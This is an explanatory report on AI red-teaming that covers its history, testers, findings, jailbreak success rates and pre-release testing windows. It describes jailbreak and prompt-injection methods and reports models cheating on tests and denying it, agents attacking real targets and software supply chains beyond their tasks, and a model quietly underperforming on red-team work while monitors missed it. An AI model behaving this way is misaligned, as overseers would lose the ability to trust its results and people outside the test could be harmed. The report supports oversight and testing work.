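# What AI red-teamers find before release, and what developers do about it

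## What AI red-teaming is and who does it

AI red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, with or without permission, to find harmful or unintended behaviour. Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia all have dedicated teams for it, according to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), and several also bring in outsiders. The companies that train and release AI models (developers) use the results to help decide whether a model is ready. Many red-teamers complain that release dates leave them too little time and that developers do not always act on their reports. Developers reply that they test more than ever and that some flaws appear only after release.

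Official definitions of AI red-teaming are loose. A US executive order of October 2023 described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". President Trump later revoked the order, but researchers still use nearly the same words. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition doesn't specify which flaws count, who should take part, what resources they need or what should happen to the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives an even broader definition in *What is red teaming?*, which covers harmful capabilities and threats to infrastructure as well as harmful outputs. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied red-teaming in practice and found that most exercises have four steps: someone gathers a group of critical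 thinkers, gives them access to the system, asks them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyses the results to repair this model and test the next.

### A test, a finding and a fix

Suppose a museum runs a chatbot for visitors, with instructions never to give away the answers to the children's treasure hunt. A tester asks for the answer to question five, and the chatbot refuses. She then asks for a bedtime story in which an old guard whispers all the answers to a lost mouse, and the story includes them. She sends the same request fifty times, each in a new conversation, and it works eighteen times. She reports the exact wording, the version of the chatbot and how many of the fifty attempts worked.

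That report is a finding, meaning a reported, reproducible way the system fails or can be misused. The bedtime story is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training to refuse, filters, monitoring or account bans. If the story also worked for a wide range of other forbidden requests, testers would call it a universal jailbreak.

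The museum's engineers could filter out any reply that contains an answer, or remove the answers from the chatbot's instructions so that it can't leak them. They decide instead to train the model on examples of politely declining such stories. On the retest, the mouse story gets the answers in one of fifty tries, but a request for a crossword gets them in nine of fifty. The chatbot has also stopped telling visitors where the dinosaurs are, because question five was about dinosaurs. Professional testers would report that refusal too. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure in its own right.

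### From war games to learned behaviour

The name "red-teaming" goes back to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours from there to the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. During the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same.

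Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 or 2019 (accounts differ), at first to attack older kinds of machine-learning system. Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, recalled in SC Media that the team's intuition about how AI fails stopped being reliable when it got access to GPT-4 in 2022, before ChatGPT's public release. The old attacks did not work on a language model, and he told CSO Online that his team had to retool completely. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then, and for many people "red-teaming" came to mean typing clever prompts into a chatbot.

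Some security specialists dislike that usage. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean?* reports the view that attacking a model by prompt alone is closer to stress testing than to red-teaming in the original computer-security sense. Majumdar and colleagues add that testing a finished product comes too late to question whether it should have been built that way. The distinction matters in practice because a real attack may go through parts of a product that prompt-only tests don't reach. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an operation in which Microsoft's testers got an application to list its internal functions by prompting it in a language with little training data. They then hid instructions in material that the model would read, a technique known as prompt injection, so that it wrote a script to call those functions.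 Running the script extracted private user data.

The larger change concerns repair, as two cases from the same Microsoft paper show. In one, testers found that a video-processing service ran an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal systems. Engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In the other, a model that reads images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the tester laid the same kind of instruction over a picture. This behaviour came from training, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a tester who finds such a prompt still does not know how often it or similar prompts will succeed, why it succeeded or, in some cases, whether the output counts as harm.

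Engineers retrain the model, and the attack's success rate falls without reaching zero. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses in its own models. An early version produced text that looked like a model's own working notes, which could take over GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. After OpenAI used such attacks in training, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't remove the weakness the way a software patch can. Bullwinkel and colleagues point to theoretical work implying that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. They conclude that developers should aim to make attacks expensive through repeated rounds of attack and repair.

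### Who does the testing

In-house staff know the system best and usually see it first. Microsoft's team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, and it now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in bioweapons. Google Cloud describes a similar team that imitates attacks that Google's threat analysts have observed. In-house testers depend on their employer for time and on colleagues for fixes. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. Microsoft concedes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that many of the highest-risk failures require specialist knowledge, languages and regional understanding that no single internal team can match.

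Automation helps red-teamers try more attacks. On a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, the automated red-teamer GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The comparison covers one type of attack on a model that was no longer OpenAI's newest, and OpenAI still uses human testers.

Paid outside experts fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tested GPT-5 on biological scenarios of their own and scored how far the model would help a novice. They used a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request. OpenAI calls this expert probing and reserves "red-teaming" for attacks on safeguards, a distinction that many other writers ignore. Crowdworkers are cheaper paid testers. Feffer and colleagues found that they typically worked under time limits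 through an ordinary programming interface, while specialists had more freedom and sometimes a model without guardrails. All these testers depend on the client for their fee and their brief. Scale AI, the firm where Oathout and colleagues work, advises agreeing before the test on what counts as a violation. This is sensible, but it also gives the client a say in what the tester can report.

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests models. Two private examples are METR, known for measuring the length of tasks an AI can complete, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their overseers. External evaluators often do more than red-teaming. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may re-run or review a developer's own tests, apply their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. The Forum adds that few organisations can do this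 rigorously and securely.

Outside evaluators need access to the models most. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators who share one connection to a model with other testers and soon hit its usage cap, in some cases with only days to work. Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. An evaluator may still feel pressure to please the developer in order to be invited back. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported persistent questions about the field's independence in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both expanding their work with outside evaluators. Apollo and others want to embed evaluators inside the developer, with access close to an employee's.

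Governments run institutes that also test models by agreement with developers, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* covers one round of these agreements, which CAISI's director welcomed as a way to expand its work. Government institutes have an obvious advantage where the relevant knowledge is classified, but they depend on developers' cooperation and on politics. The 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government before deployment, but that requirement ended with the order.

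Outsiders also test released products, either unasked or for a bounty, which is a reward for reporting a flaw. According to CSO Online, curious users with spare time, rather than elite hackers, found many of the most important jailbreaks. Siva Kumar's team imagines an attacker they call "a teenager with a potty mouth". Some outsiders now compete for prizes, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies. Academics fall somewhere between hired testers and uninvited ones. Microsoft has given unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories, including $25,000 to one at NYU (2026). Outsiders usually need no invitation, but they have to wait for the release and then find someone at the company who will read their report. Many follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports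 a flaw privately, allows a fixed time for repair and then publishes.

### From training to release

Practice differs between companies, but development usually begins with training, during which engineers save successive versions of the model, called checkpoints. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and engineers build filters and monitoring around it. Testers often receive an earlier checkpoint than the public does.

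Most large developers' safety policies call for testing in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators first measure whether the model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is why OpenAI gave some testers versions of its models both with and without safeguards, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do.

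The developer publishes a system card alongside the model, describing its tests and safeguards. After release, the developer continues to monitor the model and fix problems. Some developers follow a principle they call iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and improving the safeguards based on what they learn from the systems' use.

The stages overlap more than this order suggests. Microsoft had specialists attack the base GPT-4 model before it developed Bing Chat, then had dozens of experts spend hundreds of hours testing the chatbot, and used their findings to decide what to measure systematically. OpenAI now feeds GPT-Red's attacks into training, so some red-teaming starts before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint,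 shortly before launch, although some of the worst risks can arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The testing window is the time between a tester's first access and the release.

Models are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested, and this evaluation awareness may change how they behave. Testers of ordinary software don't face this problem, and even a generous testing period doesn't remove it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that it leaves evaluators guessing how the same model would act outside of testing.

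### Findings and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that evaluators put to every model in the same way to produce a numerical score. Oathout and colleagues ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse and found that the leading open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, produced a violation 44% of the time. Every closed model from the leading companies stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Such figures make models easy to compare, but a red-team finding can show a developer that a particular phrasing works nearly every time, which an average does not reveal. An attacker who has that phrasing can exploit it even if the model's average violation rate is low.

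Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already thought of. Microsoft's testers wanted to learn whether a model could run telephone scams, so they jailbroke one, connected it to speech software and built a working prototype of an automated scammer. Evaluators can later turn such discoveries into benchmarks.

Counting findings is a poor way to compare models, because a long list may reflect either a weak model or a diligent team. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept returning to topics where bad output was easy to get, instead of testing harder ones. A list of flaws also can't establish a risk bound, which is a justified statement that a risk is no greater than some level.

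### How far to trust the accounts

Most AI red-teaming happens in private, so the public record consists largely of podcasts, posts, anonymous interviews, small interview studies and companies' own reports.

Testers choose whether to speak on a podcast or write a post, and those with a grievance have more reason to do so than those whose report led to a quiet repair. Satisfied testers often couldn't describe the repair anyway, because they have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what a tester may say about the work. Complaints are therefore useful for learning how things go wrong, but unreliable for estimating how often. Anonymity lets people speak frankly, but it also prevents readers from checking whether the speaker sat in the launch meeting or heard about it afterwards. Trade journalism has a different bias. Several of the experts in CSO Online's article work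 for firms that sell security or testing, and such firms do better when customers think the problem is large.

Interview studies put similar questions to everyone, which is an improvement, but the groups are small and their members aren't always close to the decisions. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people, including at least five university researchers in their twenties. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 practitioners, some of them students. They based their questions on datasets and articles the participants had published, to stop them from remembering their work as tidier than it was. This makes the answers easier to check, but it excludes anyone whose employer doesn't allow publication.

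Company documents hold the most detail, but the companies choose what to include and have the most at stake. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by developers, and found specific examples of harmful output in the public reports of only three. One of those came with a full set of 38,961 attacks. In other cases the developers called the details too sensitive to share. They may well have been right, but readers cannot tell whether the developers were being cautious or avoiding embarrassment. Post-mortems are more candid, but they exist mainly for failures too visible to keep quiet, and seldom for flaws that in-house testers catch in time. For example, after models in an OpenAI evaluation got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI (2026) published an account of the incident and brought in METR and another research group, Redwood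 Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

A company's admissions deserve extra weight when they go against its own interest, but it helps to check what else the company announced that day. For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, in the same post that presented GPT-5.6 Sol as its most robust model yet against prompt injection.

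## What red-teamers report finding

### Nathan Labenz on GPT-4

The fullest first-hand account of testing a major model before its release comes from Nathan Labenz, co-founder of Waymark, a video advertising software company. In August 2022 OpenAI gave Waymark early access to the model it later called GPT-4. Labenz found it so far ahead of anything public that he asked whether OpenAI had a safety review he could join. OpenAI invited him onto its red team, where he worked unpaid for two months, 80 hours a week by his own count. He kept quiet about how that ended until November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and much of the industry was guessing why. Labenz then told the story in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), and on a podcast, which 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, replayed and discussed with him. OpenAI has long since replaced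 the models he describes, so his account is useful mainly for showing how a tester and a developer dealt with each other.

OpenAI had trained the first version Labenz saw to be purely helpful. People rated the model's answers, and training pushed it towards whatever they rated highly, which in practice meant satisfying any request. Labenz went through a list of requests a model should refuse, and it complied with every one. In a conversation about how to slow AI progress, it eventually proposed assassinating people in the field and gave names, with a reason for each. Giving testers a helpful-only model is normal, so this alone is little reason to criticize OpenAI. When Labenz asked whether the company meant to release the model in that state, the staff said no, but they wouldn't tell him when it would launch or whether they had set any conditions for launch.

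Late in the project he received a version labelled "safety", which OpenAI expected to refuse requests in every unsafe category. He asked it how to kill as many people as possible, and it declined. He changed the request trivially, and it answered. Every similar attempt he made also worked, within minutes. OpenAI's staff checked that he was using the new version and then said they couldn't reproduce the failure, so he sent them screenshots. This finding is more serious than the earlier one because the safeguards were now supposed to be working, and the people running the test had not noticed that they weren't.

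The red team didn't impress Labenz. He counted about 30 participants, of whom perhaps half were engaged, and few knew how to prompt a language model well. Some reported that the model they were testing was no better than GPT-3, which Labenz attributed to their prompts. OpenAI offered little direction or feedback.

By then he was worrying less about GPT-4 than about its successors. He told the staff that the model's abilities were growing faster than the company's control over them, and asked whether OpenAI had a plan. They politely answered that this was outside the scope of the programme. He said they had put him in an uncomfortable position and he felt obliged to tell someone more senior. They neither encouraged nor forbade this. A few friends in AI safety research advised him to keep the matter within OpenAI and speak to a board member.

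The board member Labenz reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Labenz urged the board member to try the model and look into the gap between its abilities and its safeguards. Soon afterwards, the staff who ran the red team called Labenz to a video meeting. Another tester had told them that Labenz was talking to people outside the company, and they removed him from the project. The board member then wrote that Labenz was, by the team's account, "guilty of indiscretions", and that the board member would pursue the matter internally. Labenz doesn't claim that any of this led to Altman's dismissal a year later, and the 80,000 Hours host noted that nearly everyone involved denied any specific dispute about safety.

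According to Labenz, OpenAI said he had seen a very early stage of the work. Later events partly supported this. ChatGPT launched a few weeks after his removal, running on the weaker GPT-3.5. Labenz tried his old red-team prompts on it and found the safeguards far better than those of the "safety" version, although users found plenty of jailbreaks on the first day. He concluded that OpenAI was trying out its safeguards on a weaker model first, and wrote to say he was glad. He later urged the company to stop withholding information from testers. It replied that it had learned a lot from its first attempt and would do some things differently.

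Labenz had supported the launch of GPT-4 even before this reassurance. At the end of his testing, he told OpenAI that the good would far outweigh the harm, because even the version that refused nothing wasn't capable enough to help anyone cause a catastrophe. He also told the company that it was nowhere near having the model under control, and that without progress on safety, the next generation might be too dangerous to release.

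One problem Labenz reported went unfixed for at least a year. GPT-4 would play a con artist and try to extract private information from a person, even when the request made clear that this was a crime. He repeated the test whenever OpenAI updated the model in 2023 and reported the same result, and the company thanked him. The November 2023 version refused the blunt request but still complied with a subtler one. Labenz thought OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost. He could also imagine a decent argument for leaving it, and pointed out that freely downloadable models could by then do the same.

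Labenz is the source for what OpenAI said in these conversations, and he concedes that his memory of the board meeting may have changed with retelling. He also had a reason to be gentle with the company, which featured Waymark on its website, and he says he kept the con-artist finding to himself partly to protect that relationship. The technical findings are more reliable than his account of the conversations because he wrote them up for OpenAI at the time.

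### What other GPT-4 testers saw

A month after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the Financial Times published interviews with more than a dozen of the model's testers, including Labenz. Murgia (2023) reports in *OpenAI's red team* that OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts, who tested the model over six months. Labenz's lower count may reflect only the part of the project he was there for. Each tester spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

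Many of these testers thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, was surprised by how detailed the model's help with a cyberattack was, but she and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer over the testing period. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the company for removing overt toxicity. He had tried hard to get the model to recommend conversion therapy to him, and it resisted. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, had the most alarming result. An early version proposed a new nerve agent and, once connected to outside sources of information, found somewhere to have it made. Murgia reports that White's findings allowed OpenAI to keep such answers out of the public release.

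Other testers saw less progress. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found stereotypes about marginalised groups even in the later versions. She also found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer and the only African tester, got prejudiced answers about particular groups. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could still show bias.

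These reports are easier to reconcile than they look. Kahn and White asked for plainly harmful things, which a developer can train a model to refuse, but prejudice and invented facts turn up in answers to innocent questions, where the model has nothing to refuse. Timing also explains some of the disagreement, because Labenz left the project months before the release and never tested the versions that reassured his colleagues.

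Some testers worried more about what companies would connect GPT-4 to than about what it would say. OpenAI had just introduced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use other firms' services to make bookings and purchases. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, asked what would happen if a chatbot could publish someone's private information, get into their bank account or send the police to their house. He wanted much more robust testing before anyone gave AI that kind of access. OpenAI answered that it had tested plug-ins before launch and would keep updating GPT-4. The AI agents of 2026 have made his warning more relevant.

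Aviv Ovadya, then at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought red-teaming was too narrow. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023), he explained that the practice began as a way to protect a system from attack, whereas GPT-4 could damage things outside itself, such as public trust. He proposed "violet teaming", in which people use the same technology to build defences for the institutions it threatens, before release where possible. This would be difficult for a developer because no change to one model can protect a society from fraud or manipulation. Ovadya also saw little economic incentive to slow down.

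### What recurred across Microsoft's products

The GPT-4 testers had mostly attacked a model on its own. Microsoft's red team spent much of its time on finished products, and its January 2025 review covers more than 100 of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail but give no failure rates, so their review shows what kinds of failure the team kept finding but not how common each was.

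Many of the failures had little to do with AI. Besides outdated components like the one in the video service, the team lists poor error handling, passwords left in program code and weak encryption. It also cites outside researchers who found that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot because of a leak in how they were transmitted. Fixing that leak required a more secure way of sending the data, since retraining the model would not have helped. Such flaws matter because a product connects its model to databases, files and other software, and an attacker who gets in through an ordinary software flaw reaches the same private data as one who tricks the model. Two products built on the same model can therefore have different weaknesses.

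Language models make the older problems worse because they struggle to distinguish instructions they should follow from material they should only read. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise engineers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, and that a model given private information may reveal it.

Microsoft's testers found that simple attacks often worked as well as the more complex methods studied in much academic research, and sometimes better. Those methods use a model's internal calculations to construct an attack, and they need heavy computation and, usually, full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow. The testers cite a study of 100 scam web pages that got past an AI detector, in which the pages' makers had relied on a handful of simple tricks. As long as jailbreaking a model is easy, attackers have no reason to use anything more sophisticated.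 A developer that tests only against sophisticated attacks can miss the ones its customers will encounter.

Better models were not always harder to attack. In Microsoft's Phi-3 series, the larger models followed instructions more faithfully, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak. Larger models can also interpret disguised requests that small ones can't, and they contain more information about weapons and hacking. Microsoft's red team therefore decides what to test based on what a model can do and where people will use it. The same model poses different risks when it helps a novelist than when it summarises patients' records.

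The team also kept finding harm that nobody had tried to cause. It asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their sex, generated 50 images per request, and labelled them by hand to look for stereotypes. Testers also held long conversations with chatbots while playing someone who had lost a relative or was thinking of self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user receives it than when an attacker extracts it, but they note that most safety research assumes an attacker. The team was still writing guidelines for the conversations about distress, with help from psychologists and doctors.

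Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but refusals carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, which was better than the testers expected. This is consistent with what Pakzad found in Farsi, because Microsoft measured whether the models refused bad requests, while she measured whether GPT-4 answered ordinary ones truthfully and fairly. All four languages, including English, are also well represented online, and the team leaves open whether the result holds for languages with less written material.

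### Jailbreaks and cheating in 2026

Red-teamers still find jailbreaks, though some developers have made them much rarer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although some were taking its experts longer to find. Protection varied between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026, AISI described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

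In tests from 2026, safeguards differed widely between companies. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, failed at least 98% of the time in every area tested, partly because a published jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

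The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which follows models from many developers. In a public contest in November 2026, success rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On Gray Swan's own test of requests for help with chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried fifty times at a 1.4% success rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer's monitoring stopped them first.

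Labenz and his colleagues had little reason to look for cheating, which matters more now that models carry out long tasks on their own. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the task or breaks the rules of a test to reach its goal, for example by looking up the answer or attacking a system that isn't part of the exercise. In July 2026, AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

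*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same tests, gives the rate for each model. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, wrote code that contacted an internet service outside AISI's systems, and set off a security alarm. No harm followed. AISI cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive, but it can make a model look more capable than it is.

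This kind of cheating seems to be getting rarer at the two companies AISI tested. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported in December that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Gray Swan's tracker shows GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs, though on ordinary tasks that are probably less likely to prompt cheating than AISI's hacking puzzles. The improvement isn't general, since Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, tested the same month, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

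### What agents have added

An agent is a model that acts through software tools, often for hours and with little supervision, so its failures can reach people who never used it. *Updates on AISI's work*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in July 2026, during what AISI calls a routine cyber test, agents went beyond the exercise they had been set and took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the models came from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

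AISI then investigated one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people rely on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people in the test. But it also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about where it was does not fully explain its behaviour. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a simulation.

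AISI also checked a newer OpenAI model for this kind of behaviour before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes cyber exercises in which another AI system simulated the model's surroundings, so its actions couldn't affect real targets. The model created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI found a higher rate of unsanctioned attacks than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, which means the newer model was worse at staying within its task, even as direct jailbreaks were becoming harder. The 29.2% figure doesn't predict how often customers would see an attack, because AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity to see what the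 model would attempt.

Red-teamers who use AI in their work also face the risk that it will quietly underperform. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A developer that relies on a model to look for flaws could then mistake a short list of findings for a sign that there are few flaws.

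### Where real systems surprise testers

Testers are often surprised by how much benchmark scores differ from what models actually did. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 leading models on 23 hacking tasks and checked every run individually. It found cheating in 37.1% of the passes, while earlier audits of such tests had found it in 0.3% to 3.4% of the records they examined. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of failure, reduced cheating but did not end it, and four models cheated more under some of the instructions.

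Benchmarks can also make a model look safer than it is. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, said on a podcast that some models refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out once they have tools, according to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026). A test that scores only the written reply would record a refusal. He also said the recent cases of agents breaking out of their test environments happened while evaluators were measuring how well the models could hack, with the safeguards switched off, rather than during safety testing.

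## How much time and access testers get before a release

To catch a model misusing its tools, a tester has to connect it to those tools, let it run for hours and read what it did, all between first access and launch. Most reports about how long this period lasts concern OpenAI, and many rely on anonymous sources.

### The one-week review of GPT-4o

The most detailed account concerns a test that OpenAI ran itself. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety evaluations of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date set by its leaders. GPT-4o was the first big test of the company's preparedness framework, a procedure for measuring whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that the framework allows deployment only if a model's risk score is "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place. Under that rule,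 a bad result could have stopped the launch. But OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and one of the Post's three sources said the company had "basically failed at the process".

A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the Post a more favourable account. He had realised in April that time would be tight, and he agreed a fallback plan with company leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did dry runs so that it could start as soon as the model was ready, and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the advisers who review the results that they would have limited time. He thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team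 didn't want to work that way again. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time in future.

Both sides agree that the review took a week and that staff felt rushed, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. The fallback plan supports OpenAI's case because it gave the company an alternative to cancelling the launch or ignoring an alarming result. But the plan was useful only if a week of testing could reveal the problem and the advisers had time to understand it. The critics had expected GPT-4o to pass, so their complaint was mainly about how OpenAI would handle a model that might not.

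### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, when it had previously allowed several months (article reproduced in Goldbach 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing. Some testers of o3, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

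TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it evaluated the same model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would produce higher scores, so the model may have been more capable than the published results suggested.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests and other efficiencies had let it shorten its evaluations, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

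The claim about automation is plausible for tests that somebody has already designed. A computer can send thousands of prepared attacks overnight, and the automated attacker GPT-Red has since outdone people at one kind of attack. Automation helps less with kinds of failure nobody has thought of, because someone first has to work out how to test for them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators with three weeks or less can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. These evaluators usually lack the time to design a new test, adapt an old one or re-run one that failed. But the GPT-4 testers were exploring a model unlike anything they had seen, while their successors start with a long list of known failures. Two months of testing then might therefore be equivalent to less time now,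 but nobody has published figures showing how much less.

Charnock and colleagues reviewed public reports by developers and evaluators, and describe time frames ranging from no access before release to less than a week to more than 20 business days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a comparison of AI companies. One part of it, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), gives the longest continuous access that each of several developers had allowed an outside evaluator. The details below come from these two sources and the press reports.

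| Model | Reported testing window | Who reported it | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About six months | Financial Times, April 2025, via Goldbach | OpenAI agreed that time frames had since become shorter |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week for the in-house safety review | Washington Post, July 2024, via the Sun Journal | It "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future |
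| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | One week for METR, on an earlier checkpoint | METR, February 2025 | OpenAI's own system card describes METR's access |
| o3 (April 2025) | "Just days", and under a week for some testers | Financial Times, April 2025, via Goldbach | Automation had made testing quicker, and the balance was good |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 (2025) | About a week for outside evaluators | Charnock and colleagues, January 2026 | The figures come from Anthropic's own documents |
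| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Three to five weeks at the longest | Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | Google DeepMind supplied the figure |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Over five weeks at the longest | Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | xAI supplied the figure |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Two to three weeks at the longest | Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | None given |
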